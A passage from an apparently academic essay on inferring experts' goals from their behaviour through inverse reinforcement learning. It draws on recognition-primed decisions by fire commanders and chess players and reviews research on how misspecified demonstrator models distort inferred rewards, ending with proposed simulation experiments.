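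Familiarity can also make an expert reject the right option. In the third experiment of the 2008 study, 12 specialists in one line of play first solved a position where a standard plan worked, then one where the placement of a bishop ruled the plan out. In the last position, the bishop was in the same place, but another change made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters solved this position, and none of the other seven players did. Most of those who failed had thought of the plan and dismissed it.

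### Planning deeper with practice

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) found that people plan more deeply as they improve at a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of 36 squares. Experts would have little need to look further ahead than novices if expertise consisted mainly of better first ideas. Fitting a computer model to a player's moves gives an estimate of how many moves ahead the player looks. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising continuations. It leaves out some features at random to imitate inattention.

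Thirty people played five sessions each. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they gained 90 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of strength in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and fewer oversights account for 46. Among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on their phones, depth also rose by a little under one move over the first 100 games.

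These players were new to the game, so the study shows how people improve at first, not how someone with 20 years of practice decides. Its results are also consistent with a large role for recognition. Stronger players were better at reconstructing the features of a board from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these features clearly lets them evaluate positions faster and therefore look further ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the study as part of a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead.

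Still, the model predicted the players' moves less well when search was removed, and its search involves comparing alternatives. This favors methods that infer rewards through a realistic planner. The size of the gain from overlooking less also suggests that such a planner should account for what people fail to notice as well as how far ahead they look.

Players also seem to know roughly when to distrust a first idea. Russek and colleagues analyzed over 12 million online chess games and used a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each position. People thought for longer where deeper search helped more, and stronger players matched their time to this benefit more closely. A learner could therefore use thinking time to judge how much a move reveals about the alternatives. A quick move by a strong player is weak evidence about them, because the player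 may not have examined any. A long pause makes it more likely that the player did. Pauses would be harder to interpret at a fire, where a commander may be waiting for information or for a crew to get into position.

### Where first options should be good

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. First, the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, as in chess, which has fixed rules and shows players the whole board. Second, the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through practice with feedback. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

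Kahneman and Klein also agreed that people's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they are right. This matters for recognition-primed decisions because commanders often stop looking for other options when an action feels comfortable. That feeling is good evidence of the action's quality only where the two conditions hold.

Fires meet the first condition fairly well, since heat, smoke and the effect of water follow physical laws. Feedback is also quick, but it is incomplete. The captain who took his hose through the front door learned whether that worked, but not whether attacking from the back would have been faster. A chess player can review a game with a program that shows the better move. Fireground experience mostly teaches which actions work, so it should produce workable first options more reliably than optimal ones. Results from chess may therefore overstate how close field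 experts' first options are to the best ones.

How well hospital staff can learn from experience depends on the task. A neonatal nurse who suspects an infection soon finds out from a blood test whether she was right, so she should be good at recognizing sick babies. A clinician deciding how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis sees how that patient does, but not how the same patient would have done with less, and recovery also depends on much else. Clinicians could give fluids for years and be confident in their usual amount without having learned whether it is the best one. A learner therefore has more reason to trust the nurse's decision to call a doctor than the clinician's choice of dose.

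Combat is the hardest of the three to judge. Kahneman and Klein compare warfare to poker, which is uncertain but regular enough that some moves reliably improve the odds. However, most officers practice in exercises, and a real enemy may not behave like the colleagues playing the enemy. Instructors at Fort Knox reviewed the student tank commanders' decisions the same day, which is better feedback than a war provides. But the students learned what their instructors considered good, which may differ from what works in combat.

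These conditions predict where recognition should do well, but they don't measure how well it does. Klein's fire officers counted as experts because of their experience, and Militello's nurses because of their managers' opinion. Neither study scored the officers' or nurses' first options.

### Good choices that reveal little

Even if experts' first options were always the best, a learner might not be able to infer much about their goals from those choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending a crew into a house raises a trapped person's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and the chance that a firefighter dies by 0.1 points. Going in is then the best choice for any captain who values a firefighter's life at less than 500 occupants' lives. Practically every captain does, so a learner who sees a captain send the crew in learns almost nothing about that captain's priorities.

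Typical actions tend to suit nearly anyone with reasonable goals. This is partly why they become standard, and it also makes them sensible first options. So the better experts' recognition works in familiar cases, the less a learner can tell their goals apart by watching what they do.

The learner needs close cases to find out how a captain weighs a firefighter's life against an occupant's. If going in adds 2 points to the occupant's chance of survival and 2 points to the risk of a firefighter's death, staying out implies the captain values the firefighter's life at least as much as the occupant's. Cases like this are rarer, and captains have had less practice with them.

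A high overall success rate can hide errors in the choices that matter most for inferring an expert's goals. For example, an expert might face 100 fires, of which 95 are clear-cut and 5 are close. If the expert's first option is best at all of the clear-cut fires and 2 of the close ones, it is best 97 percent of the time, which would satisfy anyone checking the assumption of approximate optimality. But the learner infers the trade-off almost entirely from the 5 close fires, and the expert chose wrongly at 3 of them.

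Unfamiliar cases are also where people would most want an inferred reward, since copying the captain would work well enough at an ordinary house fire. But his behavior is a poor guide in unfamiliar cases. He may not notice that the case is unusual, like the chess specialists who saw a familiar warning sign and rejected the right plan. If he does notice, he may deliberate without understanding his options, as the officers at the pumping-station fire did.

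This argument has two limits. First, several easy choices can together narrow the possible goals, if the fires differ enough in how dangerous they are and how many people they threaten. Second, some experts do well in unfamiliar cases. The grandmasters mostly resisted the familiar solution, so a learner with access to the very best people in a field would have better evidence than one that watched anyone with ten years of service. But the best people are hard to identify. When Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 other chess experts both solutions to the first problem, those experts predicted that 59 percent of candidate masters would find the shorter win, but none had.

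### Scoring first options at a simulated fire

Researchers could adapt Medvegy and colleagues' procedure to a fire simulator. Each commander would see a fire for a few seconds, give a first order, list other options, and then take several minutes to choose. The researchers would run every option through the simulator many times.

Raab and colleagues found that grandmasters and a chess program gave different answers about which moves were best, even though chess players share the goal of winning. At a fire, which order is best can also depend on priorities, and those are what the learner is trying to infer. The researchers should therefore record rescues, crew injuries and damage separately, instead of having a panel give each order a single mark.

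The researchers could also assign the priorities by telling a random half of the commanders that the exercise is scored mainly on speed of rescue, and the other half that it is scored mainly on crew safety. They would then know which option was best for each commander, just as Bilalić and colleagues knew that their players wanted the shortest win. If the groups' first orders differed in line with their assigned priorities, recognition would carry information about goals, and a learner could use even quick decisions. If only the final choices differed, the learner should treat first orders mainly as evidence of training.

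Some of the fires should come in pairs. In one, a familiar response works but isn't the best, and in the other, something blocks that response. Commanders who found the better option only when the familiar one was blocked would be making the same error as the candidate masters. The assumption of approximate optimality would hold up if commanders' first orders were nearly always the best ones, both in routine fires and in those where the familiar response works but isn't the best. Success at routine fires alone would not be enough to test the assumption, since almost any priorities would lead to the same orders there.

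## How far does a wrong demonstrator model distort the inferred reward?

If experts' first options are only roughly optimal, the noisy-rational model is only roughly right about experts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate inferred reward, but may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward. They expect every model of human behavior to be wrong somewhere, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

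They also point out that a false reward may do no harm in a program that only has to imitate an expert, as long as it leads to the right actions. The error matters if the aim is to learn what the expert wants.

### A guarantee and its price

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a demonstrator model by comparing the true probability of each choice, P\*(c), with the probability the model assumes, P̃(c):

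D = Σ P\*(c) log (P\*(c) / P̃(c))

D is zero when the two agree. For an expert who always makes the same choice, D is 0.01 if the model gave that choice a 99 percent probability, and about 0.7 if it gave that choice a 50 percent probability.

Their first theorem gives a pessimistic result for problems in which actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a hose. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, they can construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

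In a simplified version of their example, people pick a number between 0 and 1, and some like low numbers while others like high ones. Suppose people with an extreme taste for low numbers are also drawn to numbers extremely close to 0.9. The range is so narrow that this attraction hardly affects their behavior overall. But if someone picks exactly 0.9, the attraction is by far the best explanation, and a learner whose model omits it will infer a taste for high numbers.

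Hong and colleagues think a tiny error in the demonstrator model is unlikely to distort the inferred reward badly in practice, because the demonstrator's bias would have to fall on exactly the actions in the data. This is less reassuring when the demonstrators are experts, because habit favors the actions that appear most often in the data. However, a model that leaves out a strong habit has a large error, so the theorem about tiny errors isn't needed to explain the resulting harm.

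Their second theorem is more hopeful. It limits the expected squared error in the reward:

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average D

Here θ\* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, and the average is over the situations the demonstrator meets. If a better model halves D, the limit on the squared error halves too.

The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action in every situation, a plot of the logarithm of the action's probability against a reward parameter must bend downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. So the curve can't have flat stretches, and once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again.

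Under a strict threshold rule, the probability of a choice stays constant over ranges of reward. An expert who takes A whenever it is worth at least 6 is certain to take it whether it is worth 7 or 9. The curvature c is then zero, so 2/c is infinite and the theorem gives no limit on the error.

Softening the threshold helps only if it becomes quite soft. If the expert accepts A with a probability that rises smoothly around 6, as in the earlier sketch of a recognition model, and the learner knows only that A is worth between 3 and 9, then 2/c is about 44 when the strictness κ is 1 and about 260,000 when κ is 5. If the value of B is also unknown, the condition fails for every κ, because B has no effect on whether the expert accepts A.

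As the same commander's concern for crew safety grows, he might also return to an action he had stopped taking. At first he takes the standard action. With more concern, he rejects it as too risky and takes the next one. With still more, he rejects both, finds nothing else, lowers his aspiration level as Simon described, and goes back to the standard action.

When the condition fails, the inference may still be right, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Even when the assumed model meets the condition, the guarantee can be empty. Suppose a fire captain goes inside at all of 100 fires out of habit, and the learner knows everything about his goals except the weight w he puts on risk to his crew. The true weight is 1, and the learner considers values from 0 to 2. With invented numbers, going inside is better than staying out by 5 − 0.1w at 95 clear-cut fires and by 2 − 3w at five close ones.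 At w = 1 the second difference is negative, so by his own standards he should stay out of the close ones.

With β = 1, the average D is only about 0.07, so the noisy-rational model looks nearly right. But the evidence from the five close fires favors a weight of 0.5 over the true weight by a factor of about 66, while the 95 clear-cut fires provide almost no evidence either way. The best-fitting weight is 0, so the learner concludes that the captain doesn't care about his crew at all. Hong and colleagues' limit can't rule this out, because the probability of going inside hardly changes with w at the clear-cut fires. This makes 2/c about 30,000 and the limit on the squared error over 2,000, although the largest possible error here is 1.

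### When the right ranking survives

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a demonstrator model are harmless if the learner has unlimited data. A modest requirement is that the inferred and true rewards make the same behavior optimal in the environment where the learner watched the demonstrator. A learner that assumes a noisy-rational demonstrator is sure to meet this requirement only if the best action is always the one the demonstrator takes most often. It doesn't matter how much more often the demonstrator takes that action, or how the demonstrator divides the remaining choices among the others.

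If an expert usually acts on the first option that comes to mind, and that option is the best one in every type of situation, the theorem guarantees that the learner will find out what the expert should do in each. But a single bad routine removes the guarantee, as with the expert who always picks A although B is worth more. The theorem also requires the demonstrator to take every action occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to handle actions that never occur by treating them as very rare.

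A stronger requirement is that the inferred reward should correctly rank every possible way of behaving. This matters if a system can't do what the expert would ideally do and has to choose among the alternatives. The noisy-rational model is guaranteed to meet this requirement only if the demonstrator is noisily rational, though β may differ from the assumed value. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes strict optimality isn't robust to any misspecification, even by the modest standard.

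These guarantees hold only in the environment where the learner watched the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred with any of the standard models may fail when the effects of actions change, even if the model is right. Villin and colleagues address this problem by having the expert demonstrate in several environments.

The learner also has to know how much the demonstrator values the future. The usual way to represent this is a discount rate γ, by which each step into the future multiplies a reward. A learner cannot distinguish a reward r from the altered version

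r′ = r + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The altered reward adds a bonus Φ for arriving in a situation and subtracts it on leaving. Over time the bonuses cancel, so both rewards lead to the same behavior. But if the learner's discount factor γ is too high by 0.01, one percent of each bonus remains. A bonus of 1,000 then leaves an error of 10, and the bonuses can be arbitrarily large.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would lead to a nearly correct ranking, but they left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how far apart two rewards are and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This may overstate the danger for a learner that fits only a few weights, such as those for occupants, crew and building, because such a learner can fit far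 fewer spurious bonuses. Skalse and Abate acknowledged in their 2023 paper that its negative results might not hold for a restricted set of rewards.

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best and for mostly leaving open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. They object, too, that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing which behavior is best, while a tiny change in the parameters can reverse a ranking. Skalse and Abate's own measure ignores scale and is zero only when two rewards rank all behavior the same way.

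An invented example shows how much the choice of error measure matters. Suppose that someone prefers B to A by 0.04. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 would pick A 49 percent of the time, but a weak habit raises this to 51 percent. A learner that assumes the noisy-rational model then infers that the person prefers A by 0.04. This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the inferred ranking is the reverse of the true one.

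If the person also had a third, much worse option, the error would be small by both measures. Commanders have many terrible options, and the hardest trade-offs to infer are between nearly equal ones. An inferred reward could therefore be close to the truth by either measure and still be wrong about how much risk to a crew a commander would accept.

### Short-sighted drivers and a copied pilot

*Human irrationality* reports experiments in which simulated people had various biases and the learner sometimes had the wrong model of them. The simplest problems had 64 possible reward functions. The score was based on the probability the learner gave the true one after watching, with a heavy penalty for being confidently wrong.

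Using the wrong model did much more harm than the biases themselves. The learner's scores varied only moderately across biases when it knew the type and strength of a person's bias, but they were far worse when it treated everyone as noisily rational. Its inferences could then be so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial beliefs.

In one simulation, a person crosses a small grid of ice with holes in it, with one reward nearby at the bottom and another farther away at the top. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't see the top reward, so they go to the bottom one. A noisy-rational learner assumes they saw both and infers that the top one can't be worth much more. It would make the same kind of mistake if it inferred that the commander on the overpass had rejected the rope because he chose the ladder belt.

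But short-sightedness can reveal goals to a learner that knows about it. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward he had, so the learner gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 nats of information from watching him. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so the learner gained 0.70 nats.

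In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner with the wrong explanation for a person's short-sightedness. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to use a rough model of recognition, but none of the simulated people stopped at the first acceptable option, which such a model would have to capture.

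Hong and colleagues' experiments were more reassuring about the noisy-rational model. On three small grids, the learner inferred the value of a distant goal from a demonstrator who could settle for a closer reward. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, and others underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction. As these biases grew, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with D.

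Hong and colleagues then used data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from how the craft moved. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before they had gone far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then gave the learner a series of models that blended this program with a near-optimal pilot. The inferred position was more accurate when the blend contained more of the imitation program, and small errors in the model never led to very bad inferences.

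This evidence is useful because the players made real mistakes, not ones designed by a researcher. But the learner had to infer only one number, whereas a commander's goals involve several weights. Blending in more of the correct answer is also an unusually safe way to improve a model. A psychologist who corrects one mistaken assumption about commanders may leave another in place, and if the two had been canceling each other out, the correction could make the inferred goals less accurate.

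The two sets of experiments are compatible. Hong and colleagues mostly started from an accurate model and increased the error gradually, while *Human irrationality* included severe biases. Never thinking of an option is a severe bias whenever that option would have been the best.

### Options that the expert never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error. In their example, a supermarket sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

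In one experiment, simulated people each chose the best route they had considered across a grid with patches of lava. A robot then inferred the reward twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, so negative regret means the wrong set gave a better result.

| Did the person consider the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
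|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some options the person considered | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person did not consider | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person did not consider | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the robot usually did equally well with either set. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In cases like these, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot then infers roughly the opposite of the truth.

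Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming a large choice set. This makes the last row less likely. If the robot's set contains every option the person considered, it includes at least one that the person liked less than the option they chose, so the chosen option can't be the worst in the set.

This protection disappears if an expert considered only one option, because the expert didn't prefer it to anything. If every option the learner adds is better, the learner will infer the opposite of the truth. This should be rare among experienced commanders, because their first options usually work. More often, the expert's option is probably better than most of the others in the learner's set but worse than one or two, so the learner gets much of the ranking right but is wrong about the top.

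If the only option the expert considers is the best one, adding others to the choice set helps, because the learner then ranks the expert's option first and happens to be right. Whether a large choice set helps or hurts therefore depends on how often the expert's first option is the best.

Assuming a large choice set also makes the learner too confident when the expert considered only one option. In that case, the learner should keep its initial beliefs. If it started with no idea which reward was right, as the robot did in Freedman and colleagues' experiments, any confidence it gains is unjustified. In those experiments, however, adding options tended to make the robot less confident than it should have been.

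Freedman and colleagues also prove that choice-set errors cancel out on average if a person would make the same choice from either set and the learner is equally likely to include too many options or too few. A learner that lists every action a fire captain could have taken will nearly always include too many, so its errors won't cancel.

In one experiment, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, a bias that a real person might have because people often think of a goal as the end of a task. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person didn't consider it and took a long route through some lava instead. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the safer route. Its regret was 0.666, even though the person's choice set lacked only one of the routes in the robot's set.

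### When the error is only in β

Some errors in the demonstrator model change only the scale of the inferred reward. Suppose an expert's true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1. Since only the product of β and the reward affects behavior, the learner will double every reward. The ranking of actions stays the same, so a system that takes the best action will make the right choices.

The scale matters if the system has to weigh the inferred reward against something else, such as the cost of calling another crew. It also matters in Villin and colleagues' theory, where the system that uses the reward is itself noisily rational, with the β that the learner assumed. If the learner assumes β and the expert's value is β\_E, the loss is at most proportional to

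(β\_E / β − 1)²

A β that is 10 percent too low raises the limit by about 0.012 times a number that depends on the task, and a β that is half the true value raises it by 1 times that number. The formula applies only if the rescaled reward is fairly close to the true one. Within that range, a β that is too high gives a lower limit than one that is too low by the same factor.

An experiment in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. On small grids, they simulated experts with four values of β, from nearly random to nearly perfect, and had the learner assume each of the four values. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and checked how much probability the learner gave to the best action in each situation. Slightly underestimating β was better than overestimating it. With little data, the learner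 did best when it assumed an expert less reliable than the real one.

The two results are compatible because Villin and colleagues' formula sets a limit on the loss and excludes errors from limited data. A low β makes a learner treat each choice as weaker evidence, which keeps it from reading too much into a few demonstrations. However, Bajgar and colleagues measured how well the learner predicted the best action, not the error in the reward itself. Their experts were also noisily rational, unlike the expert who always picks A.

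If the true β varies between situations, a learner that assumes a single β can get the relative sizes of reward differences wrong, as well as their overall scale. Suppose that a captain is careful at house fires, where his β is 2, and rushed at road accidents, where it is 0.5. In both settings, the better option's reward is higher by 1. A learner that assumes a β of 1 throughout will infer a difference of 2 at house fires and 0.5 at road accidents. It will therefore infer that the choice at house fires matters four times as much to him, when the two matter equally. Skalse and Abate's result about ranking doesn't cover this case, because it allows only one β for all situations.

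More data doesn't fix errors of this kind. Villin and colleagues consider an expert whose behavior fits a slightly wrong reward, for instance because the expert is a little mistaken about the aim of the task. With more demonstrations, the learner gets closer to that wrong reward.

Even this result assumes that a single reward, close to the true one, explains what the expert does in every environment. A habit may violate this assumption, because the reward that best fits the expert who always picks A may be far from the true one. Experts whose choices never vary also fall outside Villin and colleagues' framework, which requires some randomness. A learner can approximate them with a very high β, but the guarantees weaken as β rises. Kim and colleagues' feasible reward sets don't use β, but they require a declared limit on each expert's shortfall.

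### Simulating recognition-primed experts

None of these studies inferred rewards from simulated experts who consider options from most to least typical and take the first acceptable one. This experiment would take few resources, and researchers could measure the learner's errors exactly because they would choose the experts' rewards. One possible design follows.

Each simulated commander would place known weights on occupants, crew and building, and would face a few hundred incidents with six possible actions each. The commander would consider the actions from most to least typical, accepting or rejecting each one by a slightly unreliable threshold. For half the commanders, the order would come from practice incidents, so actions that had served the commander's own goals would come to mind first. The other half would share one order set by their department.

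The researchers would vary how often the first action is the best one, separately for clear-cut and close incidents. This is necessary because a noisy-rational learner should get the broad direction of a commander's goals right fairly easily. When there are two options, the evidence for the true reward over its exact opposite is

log P(choices | r) − log P(choices | −r) = β Σ gᵢ

where gᵢ is how much better the chosen option was than the other at incident i. The learner will therefore favor the true reward as long as the commander's good choices gain more in total than the bad ones lose. The captain who went inside at all 100 fires passes this test easily, with a total of about 460, even though the learner was completely wrong about how much he cared about his crew. The score should therefore depend on how accurately the learner infers each weight relative to the others, and on how well the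 inferred reward works in new incidents, such as a rescue with unfamiliar equipment.

The experiment would compare a noisy-rational learner, one that also has typicality weights, and one that knows the commanders use a threshold. A fourth learner would ignore the behavior and keep its initial beliefs, because the noisy-rational learner may do worse than that. The experiment should also give the learners somewhat wrong typicality orders and aspiration levels, because nobody would know a real commander's exactly.

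If the noisy-rational learner inferred the weights well once first actions were best in, say, 80 percent of close incidents, current methods might be good enough wherever experts get fast and complete feedback. If it still failed at 95 percent, a better demonstrator model would be worth the effort, provided the threshold learner did well even with a partly wrong typicality order. If the threshold learner needed the exact order, researchers would have to get it from the experts before trusting the inferred weights.
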